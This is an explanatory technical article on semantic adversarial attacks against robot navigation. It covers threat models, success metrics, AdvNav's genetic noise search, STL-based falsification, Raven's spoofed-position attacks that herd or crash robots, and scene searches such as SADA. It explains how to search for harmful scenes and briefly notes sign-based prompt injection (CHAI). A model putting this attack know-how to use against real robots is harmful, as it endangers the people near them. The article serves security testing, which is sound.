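# Semantic adversarial attacks on robot navigation and perception systems

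## What a semantic attack on a robot is

A semantic adversarial attack on a robot is a deliberate change to something meaningful in the robot's surroundings that makes the robot fail at its task, although a person looking at the same scene would still know what the robot should do. The attacker might move a lamp, repaint a chair, push a cabinet into a corridor or hang up a sign with misleading words. The idea grew out of research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. In the best-known kind, the attacker adds faint noise across the pixels of a photograph. A semantic attacker instead changes the scene in front of the camera. Many such attacks need no access to the robot's software while they are under way, and some of the same changes happen by accident.

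### The robot and its tasks

Engineers often describe robot navigation as a chain of four stages. Perception turns camera images and other sensor readings into a description of the surroundings, such as a list of objects and their positions. Localisation works out where the robot is, often by building a map and locating the robot in it at the same time (simultaneous localisation and mapping, or SLAM). Planning picks a route or the next waypoint. Control converts that choice into wheel speeds, steering angles or rotor thrust. The robot then moves, the camera records a new view, and the stages repeat.

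A test that includes this feedback, unlike one on a fixed set of images, is called a closed-loop test. The feedback can help an attacker, because one misread object may send the robot somewhere from which every later view is misleading too. It can also hinder the attacker, because a few more steps may give the robot a better angle and let it recover. *AdvNav* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which presents an attack on robots that follow spoken or written directions, gives both effects as reasons why methods built for single decisions are hard to apply to navigation.

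Many newer systems merge some of the stages. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) separates hierarchical designs, where one module chooses a waypoint and another drives to it, from monolithic designs, where a single network maps images and instructions to movements. The planner may be a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and produces text. A vision-language-action (VLA) policy turns images and an instruction directly into robot movements. Merging makes an attack harder to diagnose, because an engineer can find the false obstacle on a modular robot's map but may have only the wrong turn to inspect in a monolithic one.

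Four tasks recur in the research. In vision-and-language navigation (VLN), the robot uses its camera to follow a route instruction such as "go towards the kitchen, and stop near the sink". Older VLN benchmarks let the simulated robot jump between fixed viewpoints in a scanned building, while newer ones require it to move through continuous space in small steps. The best methods now succeed on more than 85% of instructions in idealised simulations of unfamiliar buildings, but physical robots do much worse. Wang, Sheng and colleagues tested a camera-only monolithic method that, with no attack, succeeded 61% of the time in simulation and 22% of the time on a real robot. A hierarchical system reached 51% on the real robot.

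In object-goal navigation, the robot has to find an object of a named kind, such as a refrigerator, in an unfamiliar building. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018) point out in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* that this takes prior knowledge of what refrigerators look like and where people keep them, and a semantic attacker can exploit that knowledge. The other two tasks are driving, which researchers mostly study in simulators such as CARLA, and flying a drone through race gates or behind a person it is following.

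### Noise in the pixels and changes in the scene

A pixel-noise attack has a compact definition. Let $v_t$ be the camera image at time $t$. The attacker adds a pattern $\delta$ to it:

$$\tilde{v}_t = \mathrm{clip}(v_t + \delta), \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \eta.$$

The clip operation keeps each pixel value within its valid range. The infinity norm, $\|\delta\|_\infty$, is the largest change to any single pixel value, and $\eta$ is the attacker's budget. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, a budget of 8 lets the attacker shift each value by at most 8 steps. Besides hiding the attack, the bound lets us attribute any new error to the model, because a change too small for a person to see cannot have altered the right answer.

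Such a bound does not suit a semantic attack. Dimming the lights in a room changes almost every pixel, many of them by a lot, but it doesn't change the route to the kitchen. The limits on the attacker are physical. The sun stays within a certain range of heights, chairs do not float, and a sign has to fit on the wall. But a change can meet these limits and still alter the right answer, so the definition has to explicitly include a human who judges whether the answer is the same.

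Research on image classifiers got to this problem first, under the name of unrestricted adversarial examples. Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, fooled image classifiers and captioning models with large changes to colour and texture, and reported user studies in which people still found the images realistic. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, later gave a formal definition. It starts from an image with one correct label, which the model gets right, and sets three conditions on the altered version:

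1. People most often give it the same label as the original.
2. The model gives it a different label.
3. People do not rate it as noticeably more modified than the original, within a set tolerance.

The third condition is hard to meet. In experiments with 346 people, Fazlija and colleagues tested six attacks, three based on colour and three on image-generating diffusion models, and found that none produced imperceptible changes.

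The first two conditions apply to robots once "correct behaviour" replaces "label". The third does not have to apply, because a robot may follow a sign in the corridor even if a visitor notices that the sign looks odd. Stealth matters a good deal in practice because it affects how long the sign stays up, but the robot has failed whether or not anyone notices the sign.

Fazlija and colleagues note that established defences against pixel noise, such as smoothing the image and training the model on noisy examples, can greatly weaken norm-bounded attacks. Changing an object's colour falls outside that bound, which is another reason to study the two kinds of attack separately.

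### A common notation

Pixel noise and scene changes nevertheless fit into one mathematical frame, which Hamdi, Müller and Ghanem (2020), in *SADA*, introduced. An agent $A$, the trained system under attack, acts in an environment $E_\mu$. The vector $\mu$ holds the scene parameters, the numbers that describe the scene, and each of them has a lowest and a highest allowed value. At each time step the environment produces an observation $o_t$, the agent responds with an action $a_t$, and the environment moves from state $s_t$ to

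$$s_{t+1} = E_\mu(s_t, a_t).$$

The agent earns a reward $r_t$ at each step. One complete run, from the start to success, failure or a time limit, is an episode, and its score is the sum of the rewards:

$$Q(A, E_\mu) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t.$$

The agent fails when $Q(A, E_\mu) \le \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a threshold chosen for the task. The attacker cannot alter $A$ and looks for values of $\mu$ that lower the score to $\epsilon$ or below. Suppose a delivery robot's score is the share of five test routes it completes, and $\epsilon$ is 0.6. Any lighting under which the robot completes three or fewer routes is then a successful attack.

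The table, adapted from Hamdi and colleagues, gives the meaning of each symbol in three settings.

| Symbol | Pixel noise against an image classifier | Scene change against an object detector | Scene change against a driving agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mu$ | the noise itself | camera position, object, light | road shape, weather, camera position |
| $o_t$ | the image plus the noise | an image rendered from $\mu$ | the stream of images during the drive |
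| $a_t$ | a probability for each label | confidence in the true label | a steering command |
| $Q$ | a comparison of true and predicted probabilities | confidence in the true label | average reward over several drives |

This framework has two gaps. Its parameters are numbers within a range, so to cover attacks that use text, $\mu$ must also include choices from a list or strings of characters. The more serious gap is that the condition $Q \le \epsilon$ includes no comparison with a person. Switching off every light or locking the only door lowers the score, but a human driver or pilot would do no better. The allowed ranges of $\mu$ have to exclude such cases, and whoever sets them is judging what a competent person could still manage.

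### Four kinds of change

Scene changes can be sorted by what the attacker alters. One group is viewing conditions, meaning the light, the weather, and the height and angle of the camera. Changing these leaves the objects themselves as they were. Few attackers get the chance to move a robot's camera, but a company can change the camera's position without meaning any harm when it fits the same driving software to a taller vehicle.

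Appearance changes alter an object's colour, texture or shape. Li and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers optimised the textures of objects around a VLN robot until it left its path or stopped too early. Arrangement changes alter which objects are present and where they stand, including the layout of a road or race course.

The last kind uses text. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of the security and privacy of robots built on large pretrained models, describes two examples. CHAI puts deceptive instructions on signs, and the robot's model takes them as commands. PI3D also searches for a position and angle at which the text keeps working as the camera moves, so it combines text with arrangement.

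Printed adversarial patches are one borderline case. A patch is a real object that changes how a surface looks, but its pattern usually means nothing to a person. It resembles printed pixel noise, confined to a small area but with no limit on its strength. As with semantic attacks, the attacker must account for distance, viewing angle and light, so patches belong with changes to object appearance. However, they reveal much the same kind of thing about the model as pixel noise does.

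*AdvNav* describes a pixel-noise attack that looks natural, rather than a semantic attack, because its noise pattern obeys a norm bound. Li and colleagues add the same smooth pattern to every image the robot receives, and say that it simulates disturbances such as fog or dust on the lens. Dust is a fair comparison because it stays in the same part of the picture as the robot moves. Fog is a weaker one because real fog hides distant things more than near ones, while a fixed overlay doesn't vary with distance.

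Natural corruptions, such as real fog, glare or motion blur, involve no attacker, though they may vary the same parameters an attacker would. A corruption test measures how well the robot does on average over the conditions it is likely to meet, whereas an attacker searches for the worst conditions within an allowed range. A robot can do well on a corruption test and badly under attack if its failures are rare and the attacker knows where to look for them.

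The word "semantic" can be confusing because robot security uses it in three senses. It can describe the means of an attack, but it sometimes describes the outcome instead. If an attacker herds a robot into a chosen corner, the outcome has a meaning whatever signal the attacker used. Raven, which Gong and colleagues list among attacks on multi-robot systems, is relevant to this second sense. Gong and colleagues use "semantic manipulation" in a third sense, to mean misleading language input, such as a prompt that gets a robot to ignore its safety rules. They class patches, textures and signs as "visual manipulation".

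### What the attacker can touch, know and query

A threat model describes an attacker's goal and resources. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. Under this scheme, a semantic attack is an evasion attack, in which the attacker changes the inputs to a model already trained and in use so that it performs wrongly. Poisoning the training data is a different threat. The attacker may seek any failure, which makes the attack untargeted, or a specific one, such as a particular wrong turn or destination, which makes it targeted.

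Scene changes differ most sharply from pixel noise in the access they require. Li and colleagues distinguish scene-level changes, made in the environment, from agent-view changes, made directly to the robot's image stream. An attacker who adds noise to the stream has to get between the camera and the model, and someone with that much access may have simpler ways to cause harm. Hanging up a sign only requires being in the building. Scene changes are less reliable, though, because they are limited by visibility, placement and viewpoint, as Gong and colleagues observe of visual manipulation in general.

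NIST defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system and a black-box attacker as one with little or none. A black-box attacker may still be able to send inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box attackers fall in between, for example knowing the model's architecture but not its weights. White-box attackers search for an attack using the model's gradients, which show how the output would change if each input value changed slightly. Black-box attackers can observe only outputs or behaviour, so they must search by trial and error.

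To search over scene changes with gradients, an attacker needs access to the robot's model and a way to pass the gradient through whatever turns the scene parameters into an image. Hamdi and colleagues treat their simulators as black boxes because this second step is complicated and generally not differentiable. Attacks on textures can avoid the problem by using a differentiable renderer, a program that draws the scene in a way that lets gradients be computed through it.

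Finally, an attack depends on how many queries the attacker can make and what each one returns. Li and colleagues call their attack black-box because it uses no gradients, but after each trial it receives the robot's probability for every possible action and the final navigation scores. An outsider watching a real robot would see only where it went. NIST's definition of query access allows for confidence values such as these probabilities, but Gong and colleagues count access to a model's raw output scores as grey-box, so the black-box label is arguable under their scheme.

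Attackers can often avoid querying the real robot by running the search in a simulator or on a similar model, then using the result against the target. This works only if the attack transfers, meaning it still succeeds on images, scenes, models or hardware that were not used in the search. An attack described as "white-box" may therefore require full access to a model only during the search. For example, someone could use an open model to design a texture, then leave an object painted with it in front of a robot whose software they have never seen.

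Reviews of the field classify attacks in different ways. *Safety of Embodied Navigation* (Wang, Hu and Mu, 2025) divides them into physical attacks, which work through the environment, and model-based attacks, which target the model with methods such as malicious prompts and hidden backdoors. Its table of representative physical attacks lists ten, five white-box and five black-box. The physical category only loosely matches semantic attacks. One of the ten adds a constant perturbation to each input frame, which is pixel noise, and another injects electromagnetic signals to corrupt the camera's images.

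Gong and colleagues reviewed 96 papers and sorted them into four layers: the foundation model, the robot's own chain of sensing and action, the supporting services around the robot, and governance. They file each attack under the layer where the risk enters, even if the harm appears elsewhere. Semantic attacks fall into two of these layers, with misleading signs counted as attacks on the model, and an umbrella whose adversarial pattern draws a tracking drone closer than intended to the person holding it counted as an attack on the robot's chain of sensing and action. Of the seven visual attacks in the model layer, three are white-box, two are black-box, and two, both text attacks, need no system access.

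*What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026) extends such lists by tracing the consequences of each attack. For example, it describes how a patch that works from several viewpoints leads to a wrong estimate of position, which then leads to a hazard.

### Measuring success and failure

Four measures appear throughout the research. The first three describe how well the robot navigates, with or without an attacker.

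Success rate (SR) is the share of episodes in which the robot stops close enough to its goal and declares that it has finished. Anderson and colleagues insisted on the declaration so that a robot that merely passes its goal does not count as successful. In object-goal navigation, *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) likewise treats a stop outside a set radius as a failure. The allowed distance varies. VLN researchers typically allow 3 metres, according to the VLN survey by Wang and colleagues, while Anderson and colleagues recommended twice the width of the robot's body, which is 0.4 metres for the simulated robot in several of their test scenarios.

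Success weighted by path length (SPL) gives less credit for a success that the robot reached by a detour. A failed episode earns a credit $c_i$ of 0. A successful one earns

$$c_i = \min\left(1, \frac{\ell_i}{p_i}\right),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the length of the shortest path to the goal and $p_i$ is the length of the path the robot took. SPL is the average of $c_i$ over all episodes. Anderson and colleagues proposed the measure in 2018, and it is still standard in recent work such as *F2A-ObjectNav* (2026).

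Suppose a robot runs three episodes, each with a shortest path of 10 metres. In the first, it goes straight to the goal and scores 1. In the second, it reaches the goal after 20 metres and scores 10/20, or 0.5. In the third, it stops in the wrong room and scores 0. SR is 2/3, or 0.67, and SPL is (1 + 0.5 + 0)/3, or 0.5. If an attacker makes the robot take a 20-metre route in the first episode too, SPL drops to 0.33 but SR stays at 0.67, so only SPL reflects an attack that just wastes the robot's time.

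Navigation error (NE) is the distance between where the robot stops and its goal, averaged over episodes. VLN researchers usually measure it in a straight line. Anderson and colleagues advised against judging closeness by straight-line distance, because a robot on the wrong side of a wall may be one metre from its goal but still have to travel a long way to reach it.

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of trials in which the attacker's stated goal is met, and papers define that goal differently. Li and colleagues count an attack as successful when the robot completes an instruction with clean images but fails the same instruction with altered ones. By that definition, their noise had an ASR of 49.70% against HAMT, a navigation model trained for the task, and 65.96% and 87.30% against two versions of MapGPT, which uses a general-purpose VLM to choose its moves. Hamdi and colleagues instead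 report an attack fooling rate, which counts every sampled set of scene parameters under which the score falls to the threshold or below. This rate can include failures on tasks the robot would also have failed in an ordinary scene. To interpret it, readers also need the clean failure rate, which is how often the same system fails, or gives the output the attacker wanted, without an attack.

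## Turning a navigation failure into a score that can be searched

To find a harmful scene automatically, an attacker needs a score that a computer can improve by changing the scene parameters. A score that records only whether the robot failed guides the search poorly. If one setting in 2,000 makes the robot fail, a random search would need 2,000 episodes on average to find such a setting, and the runs without a failure would not show where to look. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual remedy, a cost function that falls as the robot's behaviour becomes less safe. A search can then compare two runs that both ended well and keep the scene that came closer to causing a failure.

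### What a pass or fail leaves out

A pass-or-fail objective is sparse, meaning it gives the search very little information per episode. The result comes only once, after a series of decisions, and a near miss scores the same as a complete failure. *GPT-6-Astra Lights Up Embodied Navigation* (2026) reports three runs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model on the same 100 route instructions. In each run, the agent entered the goal radius and went wrong only at termination in one to three of the failed episodes, while in five to eight it ended more than 10 metres from the goal.

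A robot can also pass an episode after making an error and recovering from it. In *BeliefNav* (2026), one VLN system left the reference route in 53 episodes and returned to it within five actions in 4 of them. Another left it in 49 episodes and returned within five actions in 13. In *AgentRoboCritic* (2026), which covers robot control in general, robots recovered from 57.7% of 12,163 failed actions by the end of the episode. A sparse objective gives an attacker no credit for causing a mistake that the robot later corrects, even if a slightly stronger change would have made the mistake permanent.

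Some failures also have nothing to do with the attacker. GPT-6 Astra completed 79, 81 and 84 of the 100 instructions in its three runs. On one instruction, it stopped 14.5 metres from the goal in one run and succeeded in the other two. If a search keeps the worst run, some of these chance failures will be wrongly attributed to the scene. Repeating the runs solves this problem, but a finer score doesn't.

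Attackers can still use a sparse objective if they can run enough episodes. *SABER* (2026), which targets VLA policies rather than navigation systems, trains an attacking model with a reward of 1 when the robot succeeds in the clean run and fails in the attacked one, and 0 otherwise. The training method compares several attempts on the same scenario, so some attempts must earn a higher reward than others.

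### How AdvNav scores an episode

*AdvNav* uses a denser objective. Its attack is bounded pixel noise, but the objective doesn't depend on that, so the same scores could guide a search over lamp positions.

Li and colleagues start with a trajectory score built from navigation error and SPL:

$$G = \lambda\,\mathrm{Norm}(\Delta \mathrm{NE}) - (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{Norm}(\Delta \mathrm{SPL}).$$

Each $\Delta$ is the value under attack minus the value on clean images. Norm puts the two quantities on a similar scale, and $\lambda$, which Li and colleagues set to 0.5, balances them. Suppose a robot normally stops 1 metre from its goal with a path credit of 0.9, but under attack it stops 2 metres away with a credit of 0.6. The robot still succeeds, but both changes raise $G$, so the search can use this attack as a starting point for stronger ones.

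The trajectory score is less helpful on short routes. The Room-to-Room (R2R) benchmark used here has fixed viewpoints, so a small disturbance often leaves the route unchanged, and $G$ with it. The final distance (NE) can also mislead. In one episode from *BeliefNav*, the robot got within 2.65 metres of its goal, close enough to count as a success. When it reached its action limit, it went back through seven waypoints and ended 9.41 metres away. Judged by NE alone, the robot seems to have got lost, but it failed because of how it stopped.

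Li and colleagues therefore add an action score, which can change even when the route does not:

$$R = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(z_t^{\mathrm{sec}} - z_t^{\mathrm{opt}}\right).$$

Here $z_t^{\mathrm{opt}}$ is the probability the robot assigns to the reference action at step $t$, and $z_t^{\mathrm{sec}}$ is the probability it assigns to the most likely wrong action. If the robot gives the correct doorway a probability of 0.80 and the next best 0.15, that step contributes −0.65. If noise changes the probabilities to 0.50 and 0.45, the robot still picks the correct doorway, but the step now contributes −0.05, and a little more noise may make the robot choose the wrong one.

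The last component, a deviation indicator $\gamma$, determines which score the search uses. The search compares values of $G$ if the robot has left the reference route ($\gamma = 1$) and values of $R$ if it has stayed on the route ($\gamma = 0$). Using $R$ on the route makes sense because the reference action is easiest to define there.

The search itself is a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate solutions and breeds new ones from the best. Each candidate is a pattern of Perlin noise, a smooth random texture that a few numbers describe. For every instruction, the search repeats these steps:

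1. Add each of ten candidate patterns to the current base pattern, and run the whole instruction with the result laid over every frame.
2. Compute each candidate's gain over the base, using $G$ if the robot left the route and $R$ if it did not.
3. Discard candidates without a positive gain. Make the best remaining one the new base, always preferring a candidate that caused a deviation to one that only made a deviation more likely.
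4. If no candidate helped, keep the old base and reverse direction, so that the next round subtracts patterns where this one added them, or the other way round.
5. Take the two best candidates as parents, mix their parameters, mutate some of the offspring at random, and replace duplicates with new random patterns.

The search runs for at most 20 rounds, or 200 trial episodes, per instruction. In the main HAMT experiment, it averaged 6.77 rounds of about 32 seconds each, so finding an attack took less than four minutes on average.

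Li and colleagues tested HAMT on 2,349 R2R instructions in 11 indoor scenes, and MapGPT on a random sample of 165 with two VLMs, Qwen3-VL and GPT-4V. They compared AdvNav with a uniform brightness shift, a black patch covering part of the image, and ordinary Gaussian noise. Each alternative had its own black-box tuning method and the same query budget. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Attack | HAMT | MapGPT with Qwen3-VL | MapGPT with GPT-4V |
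|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness shift | 7.67% | 48.60% | 55.26% |
| Black patch | 38.74% | 17.78% | 27.40% |
| Gaussian noise | 19.10% | 58.76% | 76.92% |
| AdvNav | 49.70% | 65.96% | 87.30% |

AdvNav also cut HAMT's SPL from 57.69% to 29.35% and raised its navigation error from 3.94 to 6.05 metres. Among the simpler attacks, covering part of the view harmed HAMT far more than changing the brightness, whereas MapGPT was more vulnerable to the brightness change. So a ranking of attacks found on one navigation system may not hold for another.

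The MapGPT figures may count some accidental failures as successful attacks. Li and colleagues define ASR so that the no-attack rate is always zero, so that rate doesn't measure accidental failures. The set of instructions that MapGPT completed without an attack also seems to have differed between rows. With at most 165 instructions, 65.96% must mean 31 of 47, 62 of 94 or 93 of 141, and none of those totals can produce the 48.60% for the brightness shift. If MapGPT's answers vary from run to run, a search with up to 200 tries has many chances to find a failure that the noise did not cause.

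Li and colleagues also tested which parts of the feedback mattered by removing them. On HAMT, the trajectory score alone gave an ASR of 30.85%, the action score alone gave 45.74%, and the full feedback gave 47.87%. These percentages fit a set of 94 instructions, which would mean that adding the trajectory score to the action score produced only two more successful attacks. Pure random search reached 23.40%, but that version also lacked the genetic step and did not update the base pattern.

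Most of the benefit thus came from $R$, the score that requires the most access. An outsider without access to the robot's action probabilities has to use a score like $G$, which did only modestly better than chance.

### Scoring how nearly a robot breaks a rule

AdvNav's scores need a reference route, but many failures are easier to describe as a broken rule, such as coming too close to a person. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for rules about quantities that change over time. It gives each run a true-or-false verdict and a margin, which measures how far the run was from breaking the rule or how badly it broke it. The literature calls this margin "robustness", which is confusing in a field that also studies robustness to attack.

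*SPECOLA* (Mensah and Kress-Gazit, 2026), which presents a tool for checking simulated robots against STL rules, describes how to compute the margin. For a single comparison, such as "the distance is at least 0.5 metres", the margin is the distance minus 0.5. "Always" takes the smallest margin over the period, and "eventually" takes the largest. "And" takes the smaller of two rules' margins, and "not" reverses the sign.

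Take the rule "always stay at least 0.5 metres away from people". A robot passes someone at distances of 1.2, 0.7 and 0.6 metres at three successive moments. The margins at those moments are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the margin for the run is

$$\rho = \min(1.2 - 0.5,\; 0.7 - 0.5,\; 0.6 - 0.5) = 0.1 \text{ metres}.$$

If the rule requires a distance of at least 0.5 metres and the robot's closest distance is 0.6 metres, the robot passes with a margin of 0.1. If moving a plant reduces the closest distance to 0.55 metres, the margin drops to 0.05. The robot still passes, but the smaller margin shows that the move brought it closer to failure, so the search can keep moving the plant in that direction. At 0.45 metres, the margin is −0.05 and the robot has broken the rule.

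Engineers call the search for a negative margin "falsification", and they used it to find faults long before anyone applied it to semantic attacks. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) applies it to models of a bicycle, a kite, a quadcopter and an F-16, using simulated annealing, a search method that sometimes accepts a worse trial to avoid getting stuck. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) uses falsification to test whether ships obey traffic rules.

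The margin has weaknesses as a guide. Because "always" takes a minimum, only the worst moment counts. In the example, changing the first distance from 1.2 to 0.8 metres would make no difference. Corso and colleagues note that the score can be non-smooth, which makes it harder to search, and that quantities with large numerical values can dominate it. The score for a rule that combines metres with degrees may depend mostly on the degrees. Rescaling the quantities helps, but it requires knowing their ranges, which may not be possible in advance.

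A margin is also only as good as the success rule it is computed from. In Mensah and Kress-Gazit's tests with simulated robot arms, one policy failed 5 of 50 attempts to put two mugs on two plates. All five failures fell within 4 millimetres of the benchmark's threshold, and both mugs were resting on their plates each time. The researchers inspected these runs because of the margins, but a person had to decide that the rule was too strict. In another test on the same task, they let a policy continue for one second after each of its 47 successes, and the goal condition held for the whole second in only 16.

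### Writing an attacker's goals as rules

*Automated Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Multi-Robot Navigation Systems* (Yeke, Pant and colleagues, 2025) uses STL to describe what an attacker wants. The paper's tool, Raven, attacks groups of robots that broadcast their positions to avoid one another. The attacker falsifies the position of one robot, called the target, to cause a navigation failure in another, called the victim. Raven alters position data, not the scene, and the robots in its threat model have no cameras, so its attacks are semantic only in their outcome. However, its way of specifying outcomes would also work for attacks that change the scene.

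Each formula describes how the victim should behave, and the attack succeeds when the victim breaks it.

| Attacker's goal | Rule that the search tries to break |
|---|---|
| Herding | The victim always stays more than a set distance from a point the attacker has chosen. |
| Deadlock | In every time window, the victim moves by more than a set amount. |
| Navigation delay | The victim reaches its goal within a set multiple of the normal mission time, and keeps moving. |
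| Robot–robot collision | The victim is always more than two robot radii from the nearest other robot. |
| Robot–obstacle collision | The victim is always more than one robot radius from the nearest obstacle. |

Writing goals this way takes care. Yeke and colleagues describe navigation delay as slowing the victim without causing a deadlock. But their formula joins two requirements with "and", so the victim violates it by failing either one. A victim that never moves again would therefore count as delayed.

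Raven begins with an ordinary simulated run, recording how long the mission takes and when robots pass near obstacles. It favours the robots that pass closest to an obstacle as victims and picks the nearest neighbour as the target. The search then tries random times and sizes for the false reports, simulates the mission, computes the score and proposes new values. For an obstacle collision, the score is the distance between the centres of the robot and the obstacle minus their radii, so it reaches zero when they touch. Limits on speed and sensor noise keep the false positions plausible. Raven first looks for an attack with a single false report and allows more if that doesn't work.

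Yeke and colleagues tested two collision-avoidance algorithms: ORCA, which computes each robot's velocity by optimisation, and GLAS, which learned its behaviour from data. With five false reports allowed, Raven found an attack in 10 out of 10 runs for every goal and algorithm except herding on GLAS, where it succeeded in 9. None of the undesirable outcomes happened in 10 runs without an attack. Median search times were 2 to 4 seconds on ORCA and roughly 2 to 10 minutes on GLAS.

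Raven, which uses the score, succeeded every time in a comparison with random search. Under the same displacement limits, random false reports never produced herding, deadlock or delay, even with ten of them, and caused collisions in at most 20% of runs. The search space matters as well as the score. An earlier tool, SwarmFuzz, also minimises a distance, but it can only shift positions sideways by a constant amount, and it found no collisions in the same tests.

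In a demonstration with three small Crazyflie drones, the attack made the victim take the longer route around an obstacle. The drones flew in a 6-by-6-metre room and received their positions from motion-capture cameras. The demonstration shows that the attack can work on real hardware, but not how often it would work outdoors.

### Any failure or a chosen one, one view or many

AdvNav's objective is untargeted because it is satisfied by any route that takes the robot away from its goal, whereas herding is targeted because the attacker chooses where the robot goes. We could make AdvNav's objective targeted by replacing distance from the correct goal with closeness to the attacker's chosen spot, and the most likely wrong action with the action that leads there.

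Fewer outcomes satisfy a targeted goal, so we expect it to be harder to achieve, but Raven's results don't settle whether it is. On GLAS, herding took at least three false reports and a collision took one, but deadlock and delay also took three, although neither involves a chosen place. On ORCA, one false report was enough for all five goals. Yeke and colleagues count herding as successful only if the victim enters an area that it does not visit in an ordinary run, which rules out visits it would have made anyway.

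An attacker must also decide how many situations the attack should cover. Let $c(\mu, v)$ be the margin under scene parameters $\mu$ from viewpoint $v$. Fitting an attack to one view means minimising $c(\mu, v_1)$. Fitting it to $N$ views usually means minimising the average:

$$\min_\mu \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c(\mu, v_i).$$

Suppose one sign gives margins of −0.3, 0.4 and 0.4 from three viewpoints, and another gives −0.1 from all three. A search using only the first viewpoint would choose the first sign, which fails from the other two, while a search using the average margin would choose the second, which works from all three. A robot sees a real sign from many positions as it approaches, so CHAI, the attack that places deceptive instructions on signs, optimises its text over many images.

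AdvNav falls in between, because its pattern has to work from every viewpoint in an episode but the search starts afresh for each instruction. Li and colleagues also tried fixing the structure of the noise and letting the search adjust only how the noise built up. Five randomly chosen structures reached ASRs of 27% to 34% on HAMT, compared with 47% when the search could also fit the structure to each instruction. Nobody had optimised those five to work across instructions, so the gap probably overstates how much ASR would fall if an attacker used one pattern for many routes.

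Raven's attacks are also highly specific to their situation. One deadlock attack called for a false report 6 seconds into the mission. When Yeke and colleagues shifted the timing by up to 2 seconds either way, the attack worked in three of five trials. It failed when the report came at 7 or 8 seconds because the robots had already passed the obstacle where they were supposed to get stuck.

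## Searching over viewpoint, light, weather and shape in simulation

Once an attacker has a score, they search for a harmful scene in a loop. They choose values for the scene parameters, build the scene in a simulator, run the robot through an episode and record the score. They then use the scores collected so far to choose the next values, usually favouring scenes that resemble the most damaging ones. This black-box search works the same way whether the parameters describe a camera, a lamp or the shape of a truck. Methods differ mainly in how they choose the next scene, which matters because a single driving episode can take a quarter of an hour to simulate.

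### Choosing the next scene

Random sampling ignores the earlier scores and draws every scene afresh from the allowed ranges. If a fraction $p$ of those scenes make the robot fail, the chance of at least one failure in $n$ episodes is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If 1% of scenes are harmful, 100 randomly sampled episodes have a 63% chance of including at least one, and 300 have a 95% chance. Random sampling is easy to run in parallel and also estimates how common failures are, which guided searches generally do not.

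Random sampling works badly when failures are rare. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planner of a commercial self-driving truck while another vehicle cut in front of it. They simulated sensor noise by disturbing the truck's estimate of the other vehicle's position. This doesn't change the scene, but the sampling problem is the same. In 2,000 random episodes, which took 26 hours, the truck never crashed. This only suggests that the crash rate was below about 0.15%. Two guided methods, each trained on 1,000 episodes, caused crashes in 94.6% and 3.1% of 300 test episodes.

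Bayesian optimisation uses the earlier scores to build a surrogate, a cheap statistical model that predicts the score of scenes nobody has simulated yet. The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process. For any scene $\mu$, it gives a predicted amount of damage $m(\mu)$ and an uncertainty $s(\mu)$, which is small near scenes already tested and large far from them. An acquisition function combines the two to decide what to test next. One common choice is the upper confidence bound:

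$$a(\mu) = m(\mu) + \beta\, s(\mu),$$

where $\beta$ sets how much the search values exploration. Suppose $\beta$ is 1, and the surrogate predicts damage of 0.6 for a low sun, with an uncertainty of 0.1, and damage of 0.5 for fog, with an uncertainty of 0.3. The search tests the fog next, because 0.8 is more than 0.7. If the fog turns out to be harmless, the uncertainty around it shrinks and the search goes back to the sun.

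The surrogate predicts only what its score measures, so the search can miss other kinds of failure. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) describes a search over six parameters of a driving test, including side wind and road friction. The search was about 100 times more efficient than testing combinations of values. But a version guided only by how far the car moved sideways struggled to find a small cluster of runs that failed for another reason.

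The cross-entropy method keeps a probability distribution over scenes and shifts it towards the damaging ones. Suppose an attacker sorts the light outside a building into four bins, morning, noon, afternoon and dusk, and gives each a probability of 0.25. The attacker draws 20 scenes, runs the robot in all of them and keeps the five with the worst results. Four of those five are at dusk and one is in the morning. The new probabilities are the shares among the five:

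$$P(\text{dusk}) = \tfrac{4}{5} = 0.8, \quad P(\text{morning}) = \tfrac{1}{5} = 0.2, \quad P(\text{noon}) = P(\text{afternoon}) = 0.$$

About 16 of the next 20 scenes will therefore be at dusk. The update has also permanently ruled out noon and afternoon, based on only about ten episodes. To avoid this, the attacker can mix the old and new distributions. With a weight of 0.3 on the old and 0.7 on the new, dusk gets a probability of 0.635, morning 0.215, and noon and afternoon 0.075 each.

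For a continuous parameter such as camera height, the attacker fits a bell curve to the best samples instead of counting bins. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) uses this version as a baseline. A bell curve has only one peak, so it works better when failures lie close together than when they fall in separate regions. The sign attack CHAI also uses the cross-entropy method, and the genetic algorithm in *AdvNav* is another form of the same loop.

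### SADA and its generator of failing scenes

*SADA*, which Hamdi and colleagues first posted in 2018 and presented at the AAAI conference in 2020, brought this kind of search to semantic attacks on navigation. Its aim is broader than finding one bad scene. Hamdi and colleagues wanted to learn the whole set of scenes in which an agent fails, so that an engineer could see what the failures have in common. Their method has four steps:

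1. Draw scenes at random, run the agent in each one and record its score.
2. Keep the 100 scenes with the lowest scores. The paper calls the module that does this the inducer.
3. Train a generative adversarial network (GAN) on those 100 scenes.
4. Draw new scenes from the trained network and count how many make the agent fail.

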